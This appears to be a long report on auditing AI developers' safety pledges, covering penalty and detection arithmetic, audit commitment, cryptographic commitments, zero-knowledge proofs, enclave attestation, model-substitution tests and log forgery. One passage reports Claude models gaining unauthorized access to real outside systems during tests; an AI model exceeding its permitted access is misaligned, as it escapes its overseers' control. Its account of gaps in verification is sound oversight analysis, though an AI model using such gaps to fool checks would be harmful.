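The fine must be larger when the auditor checks a smaller share of the claims. If a developer broke one of ten pledges and the auditor asks about one at random, the developer has a 90 percent chance of escaping, so the fine must exceed nine times the reward for a clean report. If the auditor asks about three of the ten, a fine of about 2.3 times the reward is enough. Ben-Porath and colleagues consider such large fines unnatural in many settings. Random requests also add nothing when a developer can hand over its whole file.

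### When commitment power matters

Ben-Porath and colleagues use the example of the 1,000 types to show what an auditor can gain from *commitment power*, the ability to bind oneself in advance. Every type can prove its number except type 1,000, which is the best type and twice as likely as any other. Suppose the auditor succeeds only by naming a developer's exact number.

If the auditor can't commit to rules in advance, its best guess about a silent developer is 1,000, because that is the most likely type. Every developer therefore stays silent to get the top rating, and the auditor is right with probability 2/1001.

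Now suppose the auditor commits to rating every silent developer at 0. Types 1 to 999 all prove their numbers, and the auditor is right with probability 999/1001. But the auditor knows that the only developer still silent is type 1,000, and would like to correct the rating from 0 to 1,000. If developers expected that correction, they would all go silent again, so the rule works only if the auditor can't change it.

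The benefit disappears if the auditor wants to keep the average squared error small. Rating silent developers at 0 again makes types 1 to 999 reveal themselves, but the very large error on type 1,000 now matters. The auditor can reduce that error by raising the rating for silence to 1, then 2, and so on, but each step lets one more poor developer hide. The best rating for silence is 61.76, the same value that readers who cannot commit in advance give it.

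Several papers have found that the ability to commit in advance adds nothing in broader classes of problems. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004, 2006) showed this for decisions to accept or reject. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) showed it for an agent who always wants a higher reward, under certain conditions on the evidence. *Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) extended it to problems with several agents, such as a dean deciding which department gets a new post.

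Their intuition also applies to silent developers whom an auditor rates at their group's average. A developer better than the average would want to prove it, so if it stays silent, it must lack the evidence, and no rule can supply that. A developer worse than the average may be hiding evidence. The auditor could persuade it to disclose that evidence by promising a rating at least as good as the average, but then the auditor couldn't use the evidence to lower the rating, which was the reason for wanting it.

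These results compare the best rule with the best equilibrium, but an auditor who hasn't committed to a rule may end up in a worse equilibrium. For example, a binding rule against bidders who disclose nothing prevents the equilibrium in which no bidder discloses and the purchasing agency buys from all of them. Commitment can therefore help even where these results show no gain from it.

### When the company decides how careful to be

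All of these results take a company's type as given, but a developer chooses whether to comply and can anticipate the auditor's likely response. *Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment* (Preusser, 2022) studies an agent who spends resources to influence its own type and can then prove it. Preusser finds that if the party deciding whether to approve cannot commit in advance, it typically does no better than it would with no information.

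Suppose a developer has enough safety staff to bring its models to an average score of 0.5 out of 1, and can divide the work among the models as it likes. The auditor benefits from approving a model only if its score is above 0.6. The developer brings five of every six models up to 0.6 and leaves the sixth at 0. The auditor approves the five but gains nothing, because approving a model at 0.6 is worth no more to the auditor than rejecting it.

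Now suppose the auditor commits to approving only models that score at least 0.8. If the developer loses little by dividing the work less evenly, it brings five of every eight models up to 0.8. Each approved model is then 0.2 better than the auditor needs. The auditor has to be able to keep this commitment, because once the developer presents a model at 0.7, the auditor does better by approving it than by rejecting it. Preusser suggests that regulations and precedent can make such a commitment hold. An auditor hired under the White House accord before the company has settled its standards can't yet hold the company to a fixed threshold.

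In Preusser's model, the agent can change how its results vary but not their average. A developer that decides to comply can raise its average too, so the result applies to developers only by analogy. The result also covers only equilibria in which the approving party believes whatever the agent proves, even if the proof is unexpected. Even so, a developer that knows the auditor will accept anything barely adequate has no reason to do more.

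In some cases, Preusser's best rule also approves a few poor proposals to make trying worthwhile for the agent. A safety auditor could hardly approve poor proposals for that reason.

### Paying to check

An auditor with the right to inspect doesn't need a company to volunteer its evidence. Since Townsend (1979), economists have studied *costly verification*, in which the designer of the rules can pay to learn the truth without the other party's consent.

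Ben-Porath and colleagues describe the best rule for a designer who has one prize to give and can't use fines. Suppose a government has one contract and wants to give it to the most careful of several developers. It names a favored developer and a threshold v*. If all the others report that their level of care is below v*, the favored developer gets the contract and nobody is checked. Otherwise the government checks whichever developer made the highest claim, and awards it the contract if the claim is true. If v is a developer's level of care and c is the cost of a check, the threshold satisfies

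E[v] = E[max(v, v*)] − c

If care is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, this gives v* = √(2c). The government checks less often when checks cost more, because the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.4 as the cost of a check rises from 0.02 to 0.08.

This rule works only if the government can commit to it in advance. Nobody lies under the rule, so every check confirms what the government already believed, and it would like to save money by not checking. But if developers expected it to stop checking, they would exaggerate.

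An auditor without commitment power therefore ends up in an *inspection game*, in which the company sometimes cheats and the auditor sometimes audits. In equilibrium, each does so just often enough to leave the other indifferent. Suppose an audit costs $1 million and always finds a breach if there is one, and finding one is worth $20 million to the auditor. The company then cheats 5 percent of the time. If cheating earns the company $50 million and a caught violator pays $100 million, the auditor audits half the time.

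Doubling the penalty to $200 million halves the audit rate to 25 percent, but the company still cheats 5 percent of the time. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties". In the laboratory experiments it reviews, higher penalties did reduce inspections, but offenders responded to them more than the theory predicts. Heavier penalties may therefore improve compliance somewhat even if the auditor can't commit.

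In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026), an auditor who commits to audit rates before anyone makes a claim can only benefit from a heavier penalty. The auditor more often checks the claims that would earn a liar the most, unless the penalty for a false claim rises too. For an AI developer, this would mean more checks on claims that allow a major release than on routine ones.

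### How likely must a violator be to get caught?

Suppose a developer gains G from a violation, the fine is F, and the auditor catches the violation with probability p, where p includes both the chance of an audit and the chance that the audit finds the violation.

If a caught violator keeps its gain, the violation is worth G − pF on average. The fine deters it only if

pF ≥ G, or p ≥ G/F

If a caught violator forfeits the gain as well as paying the fine, the violation is worth (1 − p)G − pF, and the condition becomes

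p ≥ G/(G + F)

California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could earn $50 million, less than two days' sales, by releasing a model before finishing the tests it promised. If it keeps the gain when caught, no audit rate will deter it, because it would still come out $49 million ahead after the fine. If it must also give up the gain, the auditor must catch it with a probability of about 98 percent (50/51) to deter it.

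The table shows the minimum probability for a $50 million gain under other penalties.

| Penalty for a caught violator | If it keeps the gain | If it forfeits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (maximum in California) | Impossible | 98% |
| $3 million (maximum in New York for later violations) | Impossible | 94% |
| $10 million (maximum in an earlier version of SB 53) | Impossible | 83% |
| $250 million (five times the gain) | 20% | 17% |
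| $600 million (3 percent of a $20 billion turnover, as in the EU) | 8.3% | 7.7% |

Both kinds of penalty exist elsewhere. Das and colleagues cite Virginia's toll roads, where a driver who evades a toll pays the toll plus a fee of up to $100, and China's fines for unlicensed exports, which are five to ten times the illegal turnover. SB 53 doesn't tie its fine to what the company gained, so the column in which the violator keeps the gain is more realistic for California. The Attorney General could seek more by proving several violations, but would have to prove at least 50 to offset a $50 million gain.

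Most audits also fall far short of a 98 percent chance of detection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and recognizes a deficient one 80 percent of the time. The chance of catching a particular deficiency is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32 percent, in one audit and 69 percent over three annual audits. Reaching 98 percent would take 11 annual audits, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. Inspecting all 20 controls would raise the chance in a single audit to only 80 percent. With a 32 percent chance of detection, a $1 million fine deters only violations that gain the company up to $320,000, if it keeps the gains even when caught.

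The arithmetic assumes a company cares only about money. Some executives will follow the law even when breaking it would be profitable, and employees may report the violation or refuse to take part. SB 53's whistleblower protections may therefore deter large violations more than its fine does.

### Penalties larger than the fine

Losing customers, investors or staff could cost a developer much more than $1 million. But if a violation gains the company $50 million that it keeps even when caught, and the chance of detection is 32 percent, the total penalty has to reach about $156 million to deter it. These losses would have to make up about $155 million of that.

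Reputation can't deter a developer from breaking its policies if the auditor's findings stay confidential. Even if they are published, nobody has committed to punishing the developer. Customers who like its model may keep using it, and each may reasonably think that leaving would make no difference. A large buyer can be a stronger deterrent by fixing its response in advance. For example, a government could write into its purchasing rules that it won't buy from a developer for a year after an auditor reports a serious breach.

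Delay is a particularly suitable penalty for an early release because the developer's gain and loss both depend on the value of a month's lead. Suppose a developer gains a month by skipping tests, and the penalty is to hold back its next model for six months. If a month is worth the same in both cases, the delay deters the violation when the chance of detection is at least 1/6. This threshold is the same whether a month is worth $5 million or $500 million, so nobody has to estimate the value.

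SB 53 provides for fines but not delays. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that doesn't comply. A company's board could also impose a delay, perhaps through the committee that the White House accord calls for.

A developer could bind itself by writing the delay into its safety framework. In California, breaking that pledge would then be a violation too, but the fine would again be at most $1 million. The pledge would at least be easy to check, because anyone can see when the next model comes out.

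Heavy penalties have a drawback if auditors sometimes accuse honest companies. If the false-alarm probability is a, an honest developer expects to pay aF, so the condition for deterrence when a violator keeps its gain becomes

(p − a)F ≥ G

With p at 32 percent and a at 5 percent, the penalty must be about $185 million instead of $156 million, and an honest developer faces an expected loss of about $9 million per audit. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) warns of an "over-penalization trap" created by false positives and the cost of auditing. A developer should therefore be able to contest a finding before a penalty this large takes effect.

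### Should the auditor announce how much they will check?

An auditor can announce how often they will inspect and still keep inspections a surprise by not revealing the dates or the records they will choose. Announcing the rate lets a company see that cheating isn't worth the risk.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* argues that when an auditor commits to an audit rate that companies can observe, it deters violations if the probability of detection times the penalty is at least as large as the gain from the violation. If the audit rate is hidden, companies respond to what they believe it is. Suppose the penalty is $200 million and a violation earns the company $50 million, which it keeps even if caught. A known 30 percent chance of detection deters the violation, because the expected penalty is $60 million. But if the rate is hidden and the company thinks the chance is only 20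 percent, it expects a penalty of $40 million and will go ahead.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares announced and unannounced audit intensity in a model of *machine unlearning*, the removal of deleted personal data's influence from a trained AI model. The company decides how thoroughly to remove the data, knowing that more thorough removal makes its AI model less accurate. The auditor decides how many tests to run, and cares about both how well the company complies and the income from fines minus the cost of testing.

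When the number of tests is secret, the auditor can't influence the company by running more of them, so they weigh only the fines against the cost of testing. If they expect the company to remove data so thoroughly that the fines wouldn't cover that cost, they don't test at all. Announcing the number of tests in advance lets the auditor take the company's reaction into account. Lin and colleagues prove that this always raises the auditor's overall payoff.

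Fixing rules and penalties in advance doesn't always improve compliance. If the auditor puts enough weight on fines and costs, it announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and the company removes the data less thoroughly. This is a risk with auditors who depend on income from fines or are under pressure to save money. An auditor of catastrophic risks should care far more about compliance than about fines and costs, and the model then gives no reason to keep the number of tests secret.

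In simulations by Lin and colleagues, announced auditing raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549 percent over that of a simpler auditor who ignores the company's strategy. Because the two auditors differ in more than whether they announce, this figure doesn't measure the benefit of announcing. The model was also calibrated with a tiny system of 7,850 parameters that recognizes handwritten digits, so the direction of the results is more useful than their size.

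An announced inspection rate is credible only if outsiders can check it. An auditor could publish the number of inspections promised and completed each year without revealing which records it read.

### Fixed rules in the laboratory

Experiments suggest that committing to rewards in advance is more valuable than the theory of hard evidence implies. In *Evidence Games*, Osun and Ozbay had one person decide which evidence to disclose and another set the first person's pay. In theory, it should make no difference whether the second person fixes the pay for each possible disclosure in advance, but in the experiment, doing so raised the first person's pay and made the second person's evaluations more accurate.

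Osun and Ozbay attribute the difference to an aversion to lying. Some people reveal unfavorable evidence even when it lowers their pay, and someone who can commit to a pay scheme in advance can design it with those people in mind. An auditor might similarly commit to a lighter penalty for breaches that a company reports itself. This would help most if individual employees decide what to report, since a company's lawyers may not share the students' reluctance to mislead.

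*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) tested Glazer and Rubinstein's models. A sender has two scores, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 9, and makes a claim about both. The receiver sees only one of the actual scores and should accept if the two add up to at least 11. In one version the receiver chooses which score to see, and in the other the sender does. In theory, the best the receiver can achieve in either version is to accept whenever at least one score is 7 or more. That gives the right decision for 66 of the 81 possible pairs, compared with 45 if the receiver always rejects.

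The receivers, who could not commit, earned less than this in both versions. When senders chose which score to reveal, they usually showed their stronger one and exaggerated the weaker one. When receivers chose which score to check, they checked inconsistently and often missed the stronger one. Letting senders choose did not significantly change the receivers' earnings.

Burdea and colleagues then calculated which receiver strategy would have earned the most against the senders' actual behavior. In both versions, it was one of the rules that Glazer and Rubinstein had identified as best for a receiver who can commit to a rule in advance. The receivers would have earned more by following that rule from the start than by judging each case as it came.

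## Can a company prove compliance without revealing its secrets?

An auditor may require records that a company has good reason to hide, such as a model's weights or the size of its latest training run. Cryptography can let the company prove some statements about hidden data without revealing it. By late 2026 researchers could prove which model had produced an answer, though the proofs took considerable computing time. They could not yet produce such proofs for the training of a frontier model. None of these methods can show that the hidden data are true or complete.

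### Fixing a file without showing it

A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash, that is often 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and finding two files with the same hash should be infeasible. A company can therefore publish the hash of a model's weights without revealing the weights. Anyone who later receives the weights can hash them and check that the result matches the published hash.

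*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that a hash does not hide a file that is easy to guess. If a record contains only the word "passed" or "failed", a reader can hash both words and see which result matches the published hash. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the file before hashing it. This produces a *cryptographic commitment*, which hides the file and prevents the company from later producing a different file that matches the hash.

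This helps verify a pledge to run a test before releasing a model. On release day, the company publishes a commitment to its test report. A year later, an auditor receives the report and the random number and recomputes the code to confirm that this exact report existed on release day. But the company could have committed to a report of a test that nobody ran.

Developers could also publish cryptographic commitments to the passages they redact from their safety frameworks, so that an inspector could later confirm that nobody had changed those passages.

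### Proving a statement about a hidden number

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company computes the proof from a public statement, some secret data, and a commitment to that data, then sends the proof to the verifier. The verifier, who also has the statement and the commitment, checks the proof and learns only whether the statement holds for the committed data.

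*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) gives a construction for hidden prices that a developer could adapt to a pledge not to exceed 10^26 operations in any training run. In units of 10^25 operations, the limit is 10. Suppose the developer's run used 6. In binary, 10 is 1010 and 6 is 0110.

The developer commits to each binary digit separately. A toy version uses the public numbers 2 and 4 and keeps only the remainder after division by 7. To commit to a 0, the developer picks a secret exponent r, either 1 or 2, and publishes 2^r. To commit to a 1, it publishes 4^r. A reader who sees a 2 can't tell which digit it hides, because 2^1 = 2 and 4^2 = 16, which also leaves a remainder of 2. The developer can later open the commitment by revealing r.

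In the toy version, the developer could cheat by finding both exponents and opening the 2 as either digit. Real versions use numbers so large that finding the second exponent should be infeasible. This is an unproven assumption, and Canetti and colleagues note that a quantum computer would probably break it, in which case developers would have to switch to other methods.

A four-digit binary number is 10 or less exactly when two things are true:

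- The first or second digit is 0. Otherwise the number is at least 12.
- The first, third or fourth digit is 0. Otherwise the number is 11 or 15.

The developer proves each of these without showing which digit is 0. In a standard procedure, the verifier sends a random challenge that the developer can answer reliably only if it can open at least one of the digits as a 0. The developer can instead derive the challenge from a hash of its own earlier messages, making the whole proof one file that anyone can check.

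The verifier learns that the committed number is at most 10, but not that it is 6. The verifier also can't tell whether that number matches what the run used. A developer whose run used 30 units could commit to 6 and produce an equally valid proof.

### Signed statements from a secure chip

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, or *enclave*, that the owner of the machine can't read or alter. *Attestation* is a way for an outsider to check what is running there. In Imamura's account, it works as follows:

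1. The chip computes a hash of the program as it loads.
2. The chip signs this hash, together with any result the program attaches, using a secret key tied to the hardware.
3. The verifier checks the signature against certificates from the chip's manufacturer.
4. The verifier compares the hash with that of the program they expected.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) uses attestation to show that the model a company tested is the model it deployed. The company and the auditor each load encrypted files into an enclave, so the auditor never sees the weights and the company never sees the test questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. When the company later serves the model from another enclave, the software there compares the model's hash with the one in the statement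 and stops if they differ. Each answer has a signature linking it to the audited model.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in an enclave on an ordinary processor. Processing 100,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an AI chip without an enclave. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining difference came from using an ordinary processor.

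AI chips with built-in protection have removed most of this slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of 1 to 3 percent when well-configured software served large models, including one with 229 billion parameters. Training on eight chips slowed by 10 to 13 percent. Poorly configured software lost 30 to 40 percent of its speed. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company. They tested only one machine, assumed it was secure and did not measure how long attestation takes.

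Developers also have security reasons of their own to install these systems. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes research on servers that can decrypt data only after being verified as trustworthy, partly to protect model weights. A developer that adopts such servers for security could also use them to demonstrate compliance at little extra cost.

If a program is secret, a verifier learns little from a matching hash because they don't know what the program does. Imamura proposes analyzing the secret source code inside one enclave and building the program from the same code inside another. Each enclave produces a signed statement containing the same hash of the source code, which links the analysis to the running program. He demonstrated only the analysis step, running a standard security scanner on Python code.

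Imamura recommends that whoever relies on the results should prescribe the audit, so that a developer cannot run many audits and show only the favorable ones. Schnabl and colleagues' design offers further protection because the auditor must supply the encrypted questions for each run and can therefore count the runs.

Attestation depends on the chip's secret key staying secret, and attackers have sometimes defeated the measures that protect such keys. A zero-knowledge proof does not require trusting any chip, but it takes far more computation.

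### Proving what a model wrote

For a language model, the public statement is that the committed model produced a certain reply to a certain prompt. The secret data are the weights and intermediate results. The company must prove that every multiplication and rounding step was correct, which takes much longer than running the model.

The time needed to generate a proof has fallen quickly. In 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove a reply from a model of up to 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) generated a proof for 4,096 tokens of text from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on a single chip. This took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost 6.4 cents. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core, and the verifier never handles the weights. A false proof has about a 1 in 10^31 chance of passing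 any one round of checking.

However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights. It has proved results from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. On one H100 chip, FlashProve processes about 111 tokens a second in stretches of 1,024 tokens. By default, each proof confirms only the one token that follows the stretch.

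Sable covers the whole reply, including any random choices the model made and the rule for when to stop. FlashProve doesn't check random choices, and its proof would still be valid for a reply the company had cut short. FlashProve's secrecy also weakens as it makes more proofs from one commitment, so it has to limit them to at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design whose secrecy does not weaken in this way, and which fixes the weights at publication, before anyone requests a proof.

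Proofs need exact arithmetic, but models normally run on rounded decimals whose last digits can vary with the hardware. Sable and FlashProve therefore convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, which changes it slightly. In a test on Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original about the most likely next token 86.3 percent of the time. FlashProve's converted model disagreed with the original 6.8 percent of the time on one set of texts and 9.4 percent on another. If a company proves its safety results on the converted model but serves the original to customers, the proof applies to a slightly different model from the one customers use.

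*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives published times of 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token for such proofs. For the systems with a reported comparison, proving took 10 to 1,000 times as long as running the model.

Spot checks take much less computation than full proofs. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the company commits to all the intermediate results and then opens only some of them. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. But the company has to show the verifier some of its weights, and errors in the unopened parts can go unnoticed. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of a model's layers, and in one run did this for the 80-layer Llama-2-70B. If a company tampered with one layer and the verifier sampled eight, the verifier would have a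 10 percent chance of catching it.

### Proving a test score

Suppose a developer pledges that its model will score above a certain level on a safety test. The developer could pass by training the model on the questions. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol to prevent this. The auditor first chooses how to calculate the score and what range is acceptable. The developer then commits to the model's weights, and the auditor chooses the test questions only after that. Finally, the developer runs the committed model on the questions and proves the score without revealing the weights.

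Liang and colleagues report that generating a proof for 512 tokens of text takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for 13 billion parameters. Checking a proof takes under half a second. They obtained the proving times by timing the main operations separately on artificial data and adding them up, rather than timing a complete proof of a real evaluation. At 131 seconds each, 500 questions would take about 18 hours on one chip.

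The method suits tests in which the model answers questions or rates texts. Many evaluations of dangerous capabilities instead let a model work for hours with software tools, and the developer would also have to prove what those tools did. An attested evaluation is more practical for such tests because the tools can run inside the enclave with the model.

### Testing a service from outside

An outsider can sometimes check which model a company is serving without the company's cooperation. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider may advertise one model and secretly answer with a cheaper one. The compliance concern is that a company may test one model and serve another. In the dispute over Google's Deep Think, for example, critics suspected that users were getting a newer model than the one Google had evaluated.

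Substitution of a different model is hard to detect because honest providers run the same model with different settings, such as how much randomness they allow, and this changes the replies. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test meant to tell the two apart. The tester sends 200 prompts and uses their own copy of the claimed model to measure how surprising each reply is. Honest differences in settings tend to shift all the replies in the same direction, so the test first adjusts for any shift across the whole batch. It then counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected, and flags the service if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

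The test gave false alarms at most 6.9 percent of the time on each of 26 honest services. When a provider secretly answered 10 percent of requests with another model, the test caught it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and the median was 99 percent. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees. In the same study, the older *Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) caught none of these substitutions after the researchers adjusted it to tolerate honest differences in settings.

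In one setting, though, where the provider mixed in the previous release of the same model, *API-TAIL* never caught a 10 percent substitution, even with 400 requests. A compliance auditor would often care about this case, because developers frequently replace a model with a slightly updated version. The tester also needs the claimed model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most frontier models. A developer willing to let an auditor run the comparison inside an enclave could instead use attestation to identify the model directly.

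### Proofs about training

Researchers first tried to verify training by repeating parts of it. In *proof-of-learning*, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the order of the training data. A verifier then repeats some of the training steps and checks that they lead from one saved copy to the next. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud extended the approach to prove which data a developer had used. Other researchers have since defeated proof-of-learning, but *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses the same basic idea. It records training in blocks and recomputes some of them inside an enclave, so the verifier doesn't have to see the model.

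Zero-knowledge proofs of training would give much stronger guarantees, but they are far from frontier scale. Liang and colleagues collected the published costs:

| System | What it trained | Parameters | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | A simple statistical model | 1,000 | 10 minutes, after an hour to commit |
| Confidential-DPproof | A simple statistical model | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | An image classifier | 3.5 million | 328 seconds per training step |
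| Kaizen | An image classifier | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per training step |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 100,000 training steps one after another would take 2.8 years. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports a faster system, zkDL, which needs less than a second per step for a network about the size of Kaizen's. But frontier models have tens of thousands of times as many parameters, and each of their training steps uses far more data.

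These proofs also don't hide everything. The verifier has to know the training procedure, which developers often treat as a trade secret, to check that the company followed it. ZKAudit does hide the data and the weights. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer commits to both and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later request any calculation on the committed files, and the developer returns the result with a proof. An auditor could use this to check whether the data contained a banned set of documents.

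Liang and colleagues' protocol examines only the finished model, which avoids the computation needed to prove how it was trained. A company can use it to prove the model's scores, but not which data or how much compute went into training.

Attestation is the most promising way to verify a pledge that a training run used certain data and no more than a stated amount of compute. Every machine would run an approved training program that hashes each batch of data and counts the operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) judged that this method was not ready for frontier training, because secure AI chips could not yet work together and a large run needs hundreds or thousands of them. Asad and Grunseid have since measured training on eight protected chips in one machine, but they didn't test several machines together.

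Even a fully attested training run would leave gaps. If the company started from weights it had already trained, the record would leave out the earlier data and compute, so the verifier must also check where the run began. The record also covers only the chips that took part, so the verifier needs an account of the company's total compute to rule out another run elsewhere.

### Could a company follow a secret policy?

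The poet Goethe offered a manuscript to a publisher and left a secret minimum price with his lawyer. The publisher was to make an offer without knowing the price. Goethe needed the lawyer because he could otherwise have changed the price after hearing the offer, but the lawyer leaked it. Canetti and colleagues recount the episode and show how a seller can commit to a secret price without a lawyer.

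In their protocol, the seller first publishes a cryptographic commitment to a hidden rule, such as a minimum price, together with a proof that the rule has certain properties. After the buyers have made their offers, the seller announces the outcome and proves that the hidden rule leads to it. Canetti and colleagues prove that such a protocol exists for any rule that a computer can run. It has two main features:

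- *Hiding:* if two rules give the same outcome, a buyer with realistic computing power can't guess which one the seller used with a probability greater than ½ + ε, where ε can be made tiny.
- *Committing:* if the announced outcome isn't the one the rule gives, the buyer's check fails with a probability of at least 1 − ε.

Their simple pricing examples need so little computing that a smartwatch could run them.

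A developer could prove compliance with part of a confidential policy this way. For example, it might have an internal rule to hold back any model that scores above a certain level on a test of cyberattack skills, and want to keep that level secret from attackers. It would commit to the level and prove that the level is no higher than a public ceiling of, say, 50. Later, it would prove that a model's score was below the hidden level. The public would learn that the developer had followed its rule and that the score was below 50, but not the exact score or level. Without the ceiling, the developer could commit to a level so high that no model would ever reach it.

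In Canetti and colleagues' auction protocol, the buyers make the offers, so the seller can't falsify them. Under a release policy, however, the developer tests its own model, so it could apply its rule correctly to an invented score. The scheme would therefore need a score that the developer can't invent, from an attested evaluation or a protocol like the one in *zkLLMPoT*. The developer also has to publicly register a single commitment to its rule before the test. Otherwise it could prepare several versions of the rule and use whichever one allows the release.

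The policy must also be precise enough for a computer to apply. Canetti and colleagues observe that many proposed uses of zero-knowledge proofs fail because it is unclear exactly what should be proved. Auction theorists largely agree on the properties they want in an auction, but there is no such agreement on what Google's phrase "meaningful new capabilities" means. A proof could show that a committee member had approved a release with a digital signature, but not that the member had read the safety report.

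A secret rule also can't replace the published framework that SB 53 requires. It could cover only the details that the law allows a developer to leave out.

### Cost and secrecy compared with a human auditor

All of these methods prove statements about the data a company has committed to, and the proofs can be valid even if that data is false or incomplete. If a company commits to a list of 12 models and proves that all 12 passed a safety review, the proof is valid even if the company left a thirteenth off the list. The auditor has to confirm in some other way that the list is complete.

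Proofs are much cheaper than human auditors for narrow questions that come up repeatedly. Running a million tokens of evaluation costs about $58 at the prices of Schnabl and colleagues' prototype. On an AI chip it would cost about $1.24 if the enclave added 3 percent to their price of $1.20. A Sable proof of the same amount of text would cost about $16. An AAL-2 audit starts at around $1 million. These figures leave out the cost of engineers to build the system and adapt the company's software to it, which nobody has published for a frontier developer.

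Zero-knowledge proofs are also better for secrecy, because the verifier learns only that the statement is true and has nothing else to leak. Enclaves are a compromise for material that requires judgment. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting an AI system summarize or analyze records that are too sensitive to share. An auditor could use attestation to confirm which AI system read the records and what it concluded, without seeing the records. The company could then keep its records secret even when the question can't be expressed as a formula, but the answer would be only as reliable as the AI system and the records it was given.

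A human auditor can do things that no proof can. When METR questioned Anthropic about its training, the company found that its first answer was wrong. A proof based on that first answer would have contained the same mistake. People can also ask why a model is missing from a list, interview the engineer who ran a test, or notice that a policy covers the wrong risk.

Audits and attestation work best together. An auditor could spend several weeks confirming that a company's list of models is complete and that its evaluations measure what they should. Attestation could then show, day by day, that the company is still running the system the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings expire automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold, and a change in an attested hash would be a clear trigger. The hash would have to cover the safety filters and other settings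 as well as the weights.

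## Where do real logs fail as evidence?

An auditor reading an AI company's logs has to consider forgery, a possibility that the theory of hard evidence mostly sets aside for documents like the house deed in Ben-Porath and colleagues' example. A log is a report generated by a machine that the company controls. The company's engineers decide what the machine records, and some of them can usually change the record afterward.

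### From event to auditor

Suppose a developer has promised to test every model before release, and its log contains the entry "evaluation passed, release approved". Something can go wrong at six points between the event and the auditor:

1. *The event.* Nobody ran the evaluation, or someone ran it on a different version of the model, or the model failed and someone entered a pass.
2. *Recording.* The model failed an earlier evaluation that an engineer ran outside the usual system, so no software wrote an entry for it.
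3. *Storage.* Someone with access to the log later changed "failed" to "passed", or deleted a failed attempt.
4. *Delivery.* The company showed the auditor one version of the log and a regulator another.
5. *The signature.* A digital signature or an attestation seems to prove where the entry came from, but someone else had obtained the signing key.
6. *Reading.* The entry is true and nobody has altered it, but nobody has looked at it either.

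A log entry can be false even when the person who wrote it believed it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. A log entry that recorded these tests as offline would have been wrong. Labels that sort computing jobs into safety and capabilities research can contain the same kind of honest mistake.

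### The fuel pellets at Sellafield

Deliberately false entries are harder to find because the people who make them want them to look normal. A case from the nuclear industry shows how investigators can still notice them.

In the late 1990s British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) was making reactor fuel at its Sellafield site in England for a Japanese customer, Kansai Electric. The fuel was small pellets of mixed plutonium and uranium oxide, whose diameter had to fall within tight limits. A machine measured every pellet, and workers then measured a small sample from each batch by hand. In September 1999 a Sellafield source told The Independent that some employees had reused data sheets from earlier samples, so the company had passed batches that nobody had measured by hand.

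Investigators found the false data in three ways:

- *Checking that the work took place.* Procedural checks showed that workers had skipped some of the manual measurements and logged false data instead, according to Nuclear Engineering International.
- *Looking for copies.* BNFL later identified three lots already delivered to Japan whose data sheets, with about 600 measurements each, had too many similarities, as edie reported. A BNFL spokesman denied that this was another falsification.
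- *Comparing two records of the same thing.* Kansai Electric compared the hand measurements with the machine's measurements of all the pellets. In a properly random sample, the spread of diameters should resemble the spread in the whole lot. The company picked out 16 lots in which the two differed especially widely.

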